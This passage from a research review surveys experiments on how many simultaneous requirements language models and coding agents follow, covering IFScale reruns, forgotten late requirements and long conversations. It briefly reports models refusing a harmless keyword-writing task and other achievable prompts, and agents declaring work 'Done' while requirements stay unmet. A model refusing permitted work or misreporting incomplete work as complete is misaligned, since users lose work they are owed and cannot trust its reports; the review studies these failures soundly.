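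Position can also mean the part of the prompt that contains an instruction. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, moved a block of 160 rules from the system prompt, which holds a model's general instructions, to the user's message. Two models followed more of the rules, two followed fewer, and one showed no clear change. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), compliance ranged from 26% for instructions in a tool's description to 65% for repeated instructions. But an instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation as its placement.

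Together, these results make a requirement's position in the list a poor general predictor of whether a model will drop it. Position may help predict what a particular model will drop from a long list, if someone has tested that model. These experiments don't settle whether where a requirement must be met in the work matters more than where it appears in the list, because a keyword can go anywhere in a report. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) finds that requirements due at the end of an answer are the most likely to be dropped.

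### The 2026 rerun

In May 2026 Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, repeated and extended the test in a blog post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), published with its code and data. Arize first reran GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the original prompt and vocabulary. The curves had the same shapes as before, and the results differed from the original ones by under 3 percentage points for short lists and about 10 points at 500 words, which Arize attributes to chance.

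Newer models included every word at 500. To find their limits, Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words, and the models then failed in different ways:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000.
- Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000. It often refused the task altogether, apparently because some combinations of words triggered a safety filter. Arize removed words that might seem dangerous and retried many of the requests.
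- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words. Beyond that, it sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.
- GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. On the longest lists it sometimes stopped partway and explained that it could not produce the full report.

GPT-5.5's unfinished reports count as failures in the test, but they are less misleading than a false "Done" because the model told the user the work was incomplete. A user who skips the explanation could still mistake an unfinished report for a complete one.

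Arize estimates that the overall limit rose nearly tenfold, from 200–300 instructions to about 2,000. The gain varies widely between models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit of 750 is only about three times the old one. The measurements at the extremes also rest on few calls. Including trial runs, Arize made 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 250 to each older OpenAI or Anthropic model in the replication. But the finding that the original test had become too easy for leading models does not depend on the exact limits.

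No academic group appears to have rerun IFScale, and nobody appears to have published results for models released in late 2026. The test's website, Distyl AI's *IFScale*, covers only the original 20 models.

Eliav's July 2026 experiment is the closest academic test of recent models, and its results look much worse. Five models wrote short essays that had to follow 10 to 160 rules. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models also wrote almost no essays that followed all 80 rules.

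The task is probably the main reason. Five of Eliav's rules fixed the essay's length, number of paragraphs, first word, last sentence and punctuation, and the rest required or banned particular words. A model can make a business report longer to fit in more words, but a fixed-length essay soon runs out of room. Eliav also tested mostly smaller or cheaper models than Arize did. Either way, the "500 instructions" figure applies to one easy kind of instruction, and a model released in the same year can fail to follow 80 instructions of a more restrictive kind.

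### From keywords to real work

Arize treats the keywords as a stand-in for instructions in general, but acknowledges that including them doesn't prove a model will follow every kind of instruction. Still, a model that can keep track of 500 words in one prompt can surely keep track of the six requirements in the renamed-setting example. If it leaves out the migration note, the number of requirements is unlikely to be the cause.

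The same is true of most standing instructions for coding agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed the instruction files in public code repositories and found a median length of 818 words. A file of that length could not hold 500 separate instructions of any substance. Agents may still drop requirements from such files, but the cause must be something other than the number of instructions.

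Including a keyword takes less work than meeting a requirement in real work. The model only has to write one word, and almost any sentence containing it will do. To write the migration note, an agent has to find out what changed, work out which users it affects and explain what they should do. Missing keywords are also easier to fix than missing parts of a software change, because a program can list the keywords more easily. Li, Wang and colleagues had models write a second text with the missing words and merge it with the first. This raised the share of recipes containing all 15 required ingredients from 5% to 98% for the smaller Llama 2 model.

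Keywords are also more independent than most real requirements. Including "strategy" never makes it impossible to include "revenue", but in the renaming example, an agent might find it easiest to build the alias by adding an argument to a public function, which the developer has forbidden. Kutomanov points out that even the keywords are not fully independent, because they all have to fit into one coherent text. A longer list therefore makes the writing harder and gives the model more to remember, and IFScale cannot separate these two effects.

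Elder and colleagues tried to measure this kind of tension. They tested instructions in pairs and recorded how often a model failed at least one. Queries whose pairs failed more often also scored lower on the full list, with a correlation of −0.37 for lists of ten instructions. They conclude that tension between instructions explains part of the decline in scores as lists grow. But a pair can also fail because one instruction is difficult on its own, so the pair failure rate reflects both conflict and difficulty.

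The largest difference from agent tasks is that IFScale needs no tools. The model receives the whole list, writes one answer and stops. An agent may read dozens of files, run commands and deal with errors between reading a requirement and acting on it. IFScale can show that a model can take in a long list, but not that an agent will still act on an item after two hours of other work.

McMillan's experiment comes closer to those conditions, although its sessions were short. Adding the required comment took about as little effort as including a keyword, and the agent had only one such rule to track. Still, the odds that it included the comment fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote. The decline was uneven, and the agent typically first left out the comment at around the fourth function. McMillan had not predicted this trend but noticed it during the analysis, and it appeared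 in only two of the three tasks that involved many functions. Compliance also differed by 26.2 percentage points between two tasks of similar size, a larger difference than any change to the configuration file made. In this experiment, the task predicted omissions better than the layout of the instructions did.

Real instructions also vary more in kind. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test for coding agents, includes rules about workflow, tool use and actions required only under certain conditions. An agent has to recognise when a conditional rule applies, which keyword instructions don't require. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked individual instructions from real configuration files and found that compliance rates fell into a high group and a low group, with sharp differences even between instructions of the same category. An average describes few of these instructions, so a developer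 who wants to know whether an agent will write the migration note has to test that requirement separately.

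## From one requirement to all of them: predicting full compliance

Suppose the developer in the renamed-setting example has tested each of the six requirements separately and found that the agent meets each one 95% of the time. How often the agent will meet all six also depends on whether the misses are related. If they are independent, meaning that missing one requirement doesn't change the chance of missing another, the agent will meet all six about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

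### The arithmetic of joint success

In general, if an agent meets each of n requirements independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability pⁿ. Small differences in p matter a great deal when n is large:

| Number of requirements | All met if p = 95% | All met if p = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 60.5% |

For a 90% chance of meeting all 20 requirements, p has to be the 20th root of 0.9, or about 99.5%. That allows about one miss in every 190 requirements.

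Some requirements are harder than others, so the exact formula multiplies their separate rates. Using the average rate for every requirement overestimates full compliance. If an agent always meets nine of ten requirements and meets the tenth half the time, its average rate is 95%, which predicts that it will meet all ten in about 60% of tasks, but it does so in 50%.

Correlation can move the result much further. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with ten requirements each and misses 50 requirements in total, for a per-requirement rate of 95%. It fully completes 95 tasks if the misses all fall in five tasks, about 60 if the misses are independent, and only 50 if each miss falls in a different task. Misses bunch together when one mistake spoils several requirements, as when an agent misreads the whole request. They spread out when meeting one requirement makes another harder to meet, as might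 happen with the alias and the ban on changing public functions.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same as the list grows, which turns out to be the weaker assumption.

### Adding instructions to the same task

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of instructions while keeping the task fixed. Its first test, ManyIFEval, has 216 writing tasks, each in ten versions with one to ten instructions on things like length, required words and punctuation. The second, StyleMBPP, has 500 short programming problems with one to six style rules, such as including a licence notice or keeping lines below a maximum length. The researchers combined only compatible instructions and used a program to check whether each one was followed.

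Full compliance fell for every model as instructions were added. In a review of these results, Kutomanov reports that GPT-4o's all-requirements rate on ManyIFEval fell from 94% with one instruction to 21% with ten, while its per-requirement rate fell only from 94% to 85%. Raising the ten-instruction per-requirement rate to the tenth power (0.85^10) gives 20%, almost exactly the observed result. Using the single-instruction rate instead (0.94^10) gives 54%. Multiplying per-requirement rates therefore predicts full compliance well here, but only when those rates are measured with the other instructions present.

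Harada and colleagues found the same across six models. When they multiplied the compliance rates for instructions tested alone, their prediction for ten instructions was off by 0.34 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used rates measured alongside nine other instructions, the error was 0.02. The second method is not very useful for forecasting, because measuring those rates requires running the ten-instruction test. But its accuracy suggests that misses within a response were close to independent.

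To forecast full compliance, the researchers used a logistic regression whose only input was the number of instructions. It assumes that each added instruction multiplies the odds of full compliance by the same factor. The table shows its average prediction error for ten instructions.

| Training data | Error at ten instructions |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 instructions | 0.15 |
| Up to 7 instructions | 0.09 |
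| Up to 9 instructions | 0.03 |

An error of 0.15 is large when the true value is around 0.21, as it was for GPT-4o. The number of instructions predicted compliance well for one more instruction than in the training data, but only roughly for twice as many. The regression also worked for new combinations of instructions, but these came from the same pool of 15 types, so it may not work for other kinds of requirement.

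On StyleMBPP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed the line-length rule 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time alongside five others. It therefore could not have followed all six rules more than 2% of the time, however well it followed the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro's compliance with the line-length rule fell from 99% to 20%. The share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed roughly stable, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the drop.

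### When a model does the checking

Harada and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the ManyIFEval responses. With five instructions, GPT-4o rated 81.5% of responses fully compliant, while the program rated 57.4% fully compliant. With ten, the figures were 65.7% and 21.3%.

These figures imply that the judge passed at least 56% of the non-compliant responses at both lengths. Its scores were more inflated for requests with more instructions mainly because there were more non-compliant responses to pass. Scores from such a judge are therefore least reliable for the long requests where developers most need them.

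An agent that reviews its own work before writing "Done" has much the same job as this judge. It has to notice every missed requirement, because when there is only one, overlooking it means reporting incomplete work as complete. GPT-4o is an old model, and it judged by reading. A current agent can write a script to count characters or search for a word, which should help with requirements of this kind. A script helps less with a requirement such as "explain the change clearly to users".

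### A claimed limit of five or six requirements

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) claims that reliable performance breaks down abruptly, rather than declining gradually, beyond five or six simultaneous requirements. Vasileva calls this a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change such as water freezing. The claim is based on a test of 15 models called Constraint Saturation Evaluation, in which each model writes short texts that must meet 1 to 12 requirements at once. The 36 types of requirement include avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs and beginning sentences in alphabetical order. Programs do all the scoring.

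Averaged across the models, the per-requirement rate was about 72% with one requirement, and each further requirement multiplied it by about 0.922. With eight requirements, models met 41% of the requirements but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses.

Full compliance can fall steeply without any sudden change in the model. A model that met each requirement 90% of the time, however many there were, would drop below 50% full compliance at seven requirements. Vasileva also attributes the steep fall to multiplying many numbers slightly below one. The reported threshold is the number of requirements at which full compliance crosses 50%, which is seven for GPT-5.5 and three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. "Phase transition" is a misleading name for this threshold, because the curve is smooth and the researcher chose the 50% cutoff. The threshold also depends heavily on the requirements, since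 GPT-5.5 included all 500 keywords in the rerun of IFScale.

Vasileva found that misses were nearly independent. The average correlation between pairs of requirements was 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The most strongly linked pairs depended on the same feature of the text. An acrostic, for instance, fixes the number of sentences, so a response with the wrong number fails both the acrostic and any requirement for an exact sentence count.

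Even so, the simple formula fits the averages badly. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%. Part of the gap comes from averaging over very different models. Applying the formula to each model's own rate and then averaging gives about 1.5%. The rest probably comes from prompts with easier requirements and from failures that affect a whole response. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, refused about half of the achievable prompts they failed.

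The finding that requirements rarely interfere with each other is also limited because, unlike developers' requests, the combinations tested were screened. A program rejected those that no text could satisfy, which were about 32% of combinations of four requirements and 98% of combinations of 12.

Vasileva's conference abstract describes a test in which ten models had to select objects in computer-generated scenes according to up to eight requirements. The correlation between misses was 0.89, apparently because a model that misperceived the scene got most of the requirements wrong together. A coding agent that misunderstands a repository might fail in a similar way. If so, a prediction that uses its per-requirement rate and treats misses as independent would underestimate how often it complies fully.

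Many of the misses in the text test were failed attempts, not omissions. Responses earned an average of 78.6% partial credit for the exact word count, although only 28.4% hit it. For example, a model might write 48 words when asked for 50. Some responses also passed without properly meeting a requirement. Of those that a program counted as including code blocks, 82.4% contained empty ones.

Vasileva tried several remedies, each on three models:

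- Asking for a plan first made no consistent difference.
- Asking a model to check and revise its response raised full compliance by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but not at all for Claude Opus 4.7.
- Taking the best of five attempts raised full compliance by at most 22 to 24 points. Independent attempts would have gained 51 to 54, so models tended to fail the same prompts again.

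A larger output limit also helped Claude Opus 4.7, which rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. The lower limit, which also covered the model's reasoning, accounted for some of the apparent limit on how many requirements it could meet.

### Eighty rules in a short essay

Eliav's essay experiment directly tests whether multiplication alone explains the decline. If the per-rule rate stayed constant, the result for ten rules would determine the results for all longer lists. The table compares these predictions with the actual share of essays that followed every rule.

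| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5, observed | Predicted | Gemini 3.5 Flash, observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | – | 91.9% | – |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88.0% | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77.4% | 31.2% | 71.3% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 59.9% | 1.9% | 50.9% |

At 20 rules, the prediction for Gemini is nearly right, but by 40 both models do far worse than multiplication implies. The changing mix of rules should have helped the models, because the five rules about the essay's form, which were relatively hard, made up half of the list of ten but only 3% of the list of 160.

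Eliav also checked compliance with the five hard rules separately. These rules had not changed, but full compliance with them still fell to about zero by the time there were 80 rules in total. The most likely reason is that the added rules required words that were hard to fit within the fixed length and structure, so the number of rules alone is a poor explanation.

How the rules were presented mattered less. Eliav wrote them as a formatted list, plain text, prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. Gemini was an exception. At 40 and 80 rules, prose and tables cut its per-requirement rate by 10 points or more, and many of those responses contained fragments of the model checking the rules instead of an essay. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message changed the per-requirement rate by between −8.7 and +6.6 points, depending on the model.

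### Measuring instruction capacity

Kutomanov's objection to IFScale also applies to these tests. The requirements share one text, so each added requirement makes that text harder to write. The word-replacement test avoids this problem.

In one published task, the model had to replace "james" with "hang" and "reign" with "steal" in a meaningless text of 20 words, leaving everything else unchanged. Each rule applies to a different word, and no replacement word appears in the original text or in another rule, so following one rule never changes what another requires. Each place has exactly one right answer, so a program can score every replacement separately. The task can grow to hundreds of rules without conflicts.

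Kutomanov defines instruction capacity as the number of rules at which a model still gets a given share of replacements right, with every other source of difficulty at its minimum. For GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, the capacity at 95% correct was about 37 to 38 rules. It fell to 18 to 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

This figure measures capacity for individual replacements. If a text called for 37 replacements, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the model would get all of them right only 15% of the time. The figure comes from fitted curves, and nobody could run the task it describes, because a text with 37 rules and few words to replace has to be long, while the definition sets length to its minimum. The paper measures only one old model, so the number is weak evidence about current ones. The method is more informative than the number because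 it separates influences that other tests combine.

The number of rules had an effect of its own, with each doubling multiplying the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65. That would lower a success rate of 95% to about 92.5%. Other influences were much stronger. Late in an answer, each doubling of a word's position would lower the same 95% to about 57%. The odds were also more than 10,000 times lower in a text where every word needed replacing than in one where few did.

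In about a third of the tasks, the model lost its place in the text or stopped before the end. This happened more often in tasks with more rules, including all nine tasks with 256 rules, but those tasks also had longer texts. Once Kutomanov accounted for the length of the text and the share of words to replace, the number of rules made no difference to how often the model lost its place. Someone who had recorded only the number of rules would have wrongly blamed it for these failures.

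### What the count stands in for

The number of requirements in a prompt probably matters more than the prompt's length, though the two usually grow together. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026), paraphrasing requests to make them longer, without adding requirements, hardly changed performance on the main task. Adding requirements did lower performance, and most of the drop came from the first five. In StyleMBPP, by contrast, extra style rules left the programs' correctness largely intact, so the harm to the main task seems to depend on the kind of work.

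The kinds of requirements in an instruction can affect full compliance more than a small change in their number. *VCIFBench* (2026), a test of instructions about videos, found that full compliance fell from 57.1% with two requirements to 7.5% with eight, though only 12 of its instructions had eight. But Gemini 3 Pro did better with five requirements than with four. The instructions with four more often required it to select or include particular content from the video, while those with five had more rules about format and style, which it followed more reliably.

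The success rate for even a single requirement can vary with its wording. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared different phrasings of the same exact-count requirement. One version that used "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with a plain positive instruction. Moving the target later in the positive instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 points.

The number of requirements is therefore a useful predictor when a new request resembles those already tested, as in ManyIFEval, where a larger number meant more of the same kinds of instruction. It is much less useful for comparing a list of keywords with a software change. A developer who needs to know how often an agent will complete requests with 20 requirements should test it on requests of that length and kind. Multiplying success rates measured one requirement at a time will probably give too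 high an estimate.

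## Requirements that fall due late: the prospective-memory experiments

Requirements in the same request can fall due at different times. In the renamed-setting example, the ban on changing public signatures applies from the first edit, but the agent can't finish the migration note until its changes are final. By then it may have made dozens of tool calls since reading the request.

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something later while busy with something else. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) distinguishes it from the recall of facts, because someone can know exactly what they meant to do and still fail to do it at the right moment. The trigger may be a time (take a pill at nine) or an event (pass on a message when a colleague arrives). Leaving the original in the photocopier, a post-completion error, is a failure of prospective memory.

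*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) applies four stages from psychology to agents: forming an intention, retaining it, initiating it at the right moment and executing it. An agent that misses the migration note when reading the request never forms the intention. Retention should be easier for a model than for a person, because the request normally stays in the prompt. Initiation may still fail, because nothing in the prompt signals that the note is now due.

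### Formatting instructions with extra work

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, a March 2026 study, Avni Mittal tested whether models show a similar weakness. Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, a public set of writing tasks with instructions that a program can check. The instructions include using only capital letters, avoiding commas, writing an exact number of bullet points and ending with a particular phrase. After each prompt, Mittal added "Additionally, please also complete the following" and a second task. Three models answered over 8,000 prompts across the study, and programs did all the scoring.

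The table shows how often each model followed the formatting instruction, in percent.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
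| Summary of a news article | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Compliance fell in every case, by between 1.1 and 19.5 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 2–21%). DeepSeek and Llama complied more often with three arithmetic problems than with one, so compliance did not fall steadily as the work grew. The results for five problems have wide margins of error, and the largest fall, o4-mini's 19.5 points, was not statistically significant.

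The type of instruction mattered more. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek's compliance with instructions to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 points, and the other two models' by 17. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words fell by at most 11 points. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every word the model writes, while a closing phrase matters only once, perhaps hundreds of words after the instruction.

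Two other large falls fit this explanation less well. Llama lost 50 points on putting the whole answer into JSON, a structured data format, and DeepSeek lost 44 on writing an exact number of bullet points. Both requirements apply to the whole answer and do not fall due at the end. Mittal also used only six prompts of each type, so a fall of 50 points amounts to about three prompts.

### Forgotten, or read differently?

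Mittal read all 187 answers in which a model solved the added task but broke a formatting instruction it had followed without that task. In 44 of them, the required ending appeared partway through the answer. One prompt called for a rap song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and no further words, and then for a summary of a news article. The o4-mini model ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary.

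In another 51 answers, the model kept the required format for the first task and used a different one for the second. For example, o4-mini had to give exactly three names for a dog as bullet points and then solve an arithmetic problem. It listed three names, then wrote its arithmetic as four more bullet points. The program counted seven bullet points and marked the answer as a failure.

A person might well have answered both prompts the same way. The model applied each instruction to the task it came with, while the program applied it to the whole answer. These two groups make up about half of the 187 failures, so the study probably overstates how often models forget. Agents can make a similar timing mistake. An agent that runs the tests as its "last step" and then makes another edit has run them too early.

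In a second experiment, Mittal combined up to five instructions in one prompt. The results give less reason to single out late requirements. A postscript has to be added at the end of the response, but DeepSeek added it every time and Llama did so 98.6% of the time. The rate for o4-mini was only 77.8%. DeepSeek's lowest rate was 71.4%, for highlighting an exact number of sections.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, more closely compares requirements due early and late in a reply. (The "omission constraints" in the title are prohibitions, not dropped requirements.) Models investigated a simulated server fault and had to begin every reply with one short tag and end it with another. In ordinary conversations, Qwen 3.5 always wrote the opening tag in its incident reports but wrote the closing one only 23–47% of the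 time, depending on the length of the conversation. Nemotron also left out the closing tag more often than the opening one, but Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 4 almost always wrote both.

### Effects on the other task

The formatting instructions also made models less accurate on the added tasks. On single arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.9% for o4-mini, from 87.8% to 84.4% for DeepSeek and from 94.4% to 83.3% for Llama. It fell by 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions and hardly changed on trivia.

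Mittal's most dramatic figure is a fall in o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy from 93% to 27%. The model scored 93% on one problem without a formatting instruction and 27% on three problems with the instruction. Mittal did not test three problems without the instruction, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the formatting rather than the extra arithmetic. The model also did better with five problems (54%) than with three, which neither cause explains.

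### Reminders in the prompt

Mittal next tried a prompt that gave the formatting instruction under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", then the added task, and finally a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above. Compliance rose to 90–100% in every condition and was usually higher than in the original test with no added task.

But the new prompt changed more than the reminder. It also left out the original writing task, so the model had one task instead of two, and answers to the trivia prompts averaged 248 tokens instead of 558. With no song to write, the model could no longer make the mistake of putting "Peace!" at the end of the song and then continuing. Mittal acknowledges that the study did not test the parts of the new prompt separately, so the recovery is weak evidence that any one of them caused it.

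The experiment with several instructions tested the closing sentence more directly, by comparing prompts with and without it. On average, the sentence raised full compliance by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect ranged from a gain of 30 points to a loss of 30 across conditions, but each condition had only about ten prompts. With five instructions and three arithmetic problems, o4-mini followed all five instructions in 25% of answers without the sentence and 40% with it.

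Mittal concludes that one general reminder cannot keep several requirements prominent at once. Alternatively, the reminder may never have helped much, and the earlier recovery may have come mostly from the other changes. The second experiment can't settle this, because models already followed single instructions almost perfectly without the reminder, which left little room for improvement.

All of these reminders came before the model started writing. In the human experiments, a cue worked when it appeared just before the forgotten step, and a scaffold can do something similar by adding a message during a run. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system that does this. In its example, an agent told to run the tests after every edit quietly stops doing so after 20 tool calls. The developers consistently saw such lapses in sessions of more than 15 calls.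 Their scaffold inserts short reminders as user messages because the model tends to overlook another system message. They report that agents work measurably better with the reminders.

*Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses a separate memory agent to track requirements and unfinished goals and decide when to interrupt with a reminder. These selective reminders improved performance on long tasks.

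Liu and Gabriel found that more reminders are not always better. They tested eight models in a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 deferred tasks, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opened. Some cues were visible only if the agent checked the clock or another source of information. The score, out of 100%, penalised missed and mistimed actions.

Without reminders, the models averaged 60.0%. When the scaffold prompted them every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking, their wrong actions rose from 199 to 489 and the average fell to 57.8%. Letting each agent decide whether to turn the reminders on gave the best result, 65.1%. Even then, agents completed only 10% of the tasks whose cue was hidden somewhere other than the clock, where a reminder to check helps little if the agent doesn't know where to look.

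### Three meanings of position

Researchers use "position" to mean an instruction's place in the prompt, the place in the output where the model has to follow it, or the time since the model read it. These three can have different effects. Moving the migration note to the top of the developer's list changes its place in the prompt, but the agent still has to write it after the rename.

Kutomanov's word-replacement test separates the effect of a rule's position in the list from the effect of where in the answer the model applies it. For GPT-4o mini, the position in the answer mattered far more. Accuracy stayed almost level until around the 80th word of the answer in short texts and around the 600th in the longest ones, then fell steeply. Early in the answer, accuracy was lower for longer texts, but far into the answer, text length made hardly any difference.

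As an answer grows, the model also gets further from the rules at the top of the prompt. Kutomanov suggests that this distance may explain the decline, but did not test the idea. A single answer is a poor test because position in the output and distance from the instruction increase together.

A conversation allows a better test, because the model starts a new reply at every turn. In Gamage's experiment, models read the instructions at turn 2 and had to write the same kind of incident report at some point between turns 5 and 25. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25. Qwen 3.5's compliance fell from 60% to 10%. Both models still included a required incident number in every report, and Gemma 4 never broke any of the rules in these conversations.

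For at least some models, these results contradict Mittal's finding that prohibitions are nearly safe from being dropped. The type of ban seems to matter. Mistral obeyed bans on the word "however" and on the first person at least 90% of the time throughout. Models often use bullet points in incident reports, so the ban on bullet points probably works against a stronger habit.

Time since the instruction may be only part of the cause, because a model also sees its own earlier replies. Once it has used bullet points, they remain in the conversation as an example. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with a running sum in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. When they planted more errors in the earlier turns, models made more mistakes later. Recent models that reason before answering did not show this effect.

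### Fifty-turn conversations

Several tests from 2024 had already found declines over shorter conversations or within long answers. Kutomanov's review covers three of them. In MMMT-IF, which adds formatting requirements during conversations about images, the share of requirements that models met fell from 81% to 64% over 20 turns. Multi-IF found declines within three turns. LongGenBench found them within single long answers, where models had to include particular facts at set places.

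*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) extended the conversations to 50 turns and tested 11 models. Simulated users asked everyday questions while the models had to keep following requirements taken from real conversations, such as avoiding pronouns. A judge model checked whether each reply met all the current requirements. The table shows the drop, from the first turn to the last, in the share of replies that did.

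| Requirements in force | Average fall | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One throughout | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three throughout | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, rising to three | 63% | 40% |

The paper's introduction reports falls of over 11% for one requirement, which is close to the best model's result, and over 38% for several, which matches the average for all models. The 63% fall partly reflects the larger number of requirements, because it compares replies that had to meet one requirement with replies that had to meet three.

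In another set of conversations, users replaced the requirement every five or ten turns. Each time, compliance returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A model can therefore still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation. Compliance depends more on how long ago the user gave the instruction, or how many times the model has since broken it, than on the length of the conversation. Length may still have some effect, because compliance often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start.

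The judge's errors could exaggerate the decline. In a separate check, it wrongly rejected 11.5% of correct answers. Kutomanov points out that this is as large as the reported fall of over 11% for one requirement, and that the data don't show whether the error rate grows during a conversation. A constant error rate would lower every score without producing a steady decline.

The other problem is that Canaverde and colleagues cut off the oldest turns when a conversation exceeded a model's limit, which could remove the requirement itself. Cutting turns cannot explain the whole decline, because the average still fell by 27% in a mixed set of conversations where users had stated every current requirement within the previous 15 turns.

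### Does a longer agent run lose more requirements?

These conversations involve no tools, and each reply answers a new question. In an agent's run, problems like failed commands and unexpected errors add steps and also make the work harder. To test whether the number of steps itself matters, an experimenter would have to make the run longer without making the work harder, then count the requirements the agent misses.

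*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) comes closest to testing whether agents follow requirements that fall due late. The agent read sixteen engineering rules once, then worked through 24, 48 or 96 unrelated programming tasks, seeing each only after finishing the last. A program checked every file against every rule. Compliance held throughout the sequence, even when the context reached about 140,000 tokens, and the agent did not reread the rules. There were only seven runs, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents generally lose their instructions after 15 tool calls.

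In McMillan's coding sessions, by contrast, the agent became less likely to add a required comment as it wrote more functions. But the type of file changed during those sessions, and compliance declined in some types and stayed high in others. The agent also hadn't permanently lost the instruction, since it still added the comment to 55% of functions after its first omission.

Shubhra Mittal (a different researcher from Avni Mittal) controlled the kind of work more tightly in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026). Nine mostly older models performed the same type of operation, such as updating account balances, 2 to 32 times. Success fell as the number of operations grew, and shortening the conversation history made the decline steeper. Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context. However, shortening the history also removed part of the model's record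 of its own work, so length was not the only thing that changed. The study mainly measures whether results are correct at each step and at the end. It does not count missed requirements, and one wrong calculation can make a result incorrect even if the model remembers every instruction.

No published experiment appears to show that adding steps, without making the work harder, causes an agent to drop more requirements. There is the least evidence for requirements like the migration note. The sixteen engineering rules and McMillan's comment applied repeatedly, so each file or function that followed them gave the agent an example to copy. The migration note is due once, after the main work, so the agent has no earlier note to copy.

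## Software built from long specifications: where agents lose requirements

The experiments on late requirements mostly tested whether models forget instructions they have already read. An agent building a whole program from a long specification can forget a requirement during the long run, but it can also miss one before it writes any code. Zeng and colleagues tried to separate these causes in a November 2025 study of end-to-end software development, and traced more than half of the unmet requirements to planning and only 1.9% to forgetting during the run.

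### Fifty projects built from scratch

Zeng and colleagues took 50 projects from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. For each project, a language model drafted a requirements document from the code and readme file, and people corrected it. On average, a project had 19 source files, 2,000 lines of code and nearly 60 requirements. The agents had to write each program from its requirements document, starting in an empty working environment.

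The researchers compared three ways of organising the work, using the same scaffold and tools. In the first, one agent did everything. In the second, a developer agent wrote the code, and a tester agent then wrote tests and fixed whatever failed. The third added a designer agent, which wrote a plan before the developer started. The table shows the per-requirement rate for two models.

| Workflow | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
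|---|---|---|
| One agent | 43.0% | 48.5% |
| Developer, tester | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Designer, developer, tester | 32.8% | 22.6% |

Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro took an average of about 80 of its 200 permitted steps, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that it often submitted its work too early. It was told to write code and tests, then debug until all the tests passed. But an agent that overlooks a feature writes neither the code nor a test for it, so the omission cannot make any of its tests fail. Across the study, the agents' own tests passed 93.1% of the time, compared with 59.7% for tests adapted from the original projects.

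It seems that agents that missed a requirement could often have met it on another attempt. Of the requirements tested in three runs of the developer–tester workflow with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agents met 796 in all three runs and 526 in only one. Some of this variation probably comes from inconsistent verdicts by the judge model.

### Overlooked, misread or forgotten

To find out what went wrong, the researchers sampled 1,000 unmet requirements from the Gemini 2.5 Pro runs. A language model proposed labels for each one and people corrected them. (The paper's text and tables disagree on two of the shares. The figures here come from the tables, where the categories add up to about 100%.)

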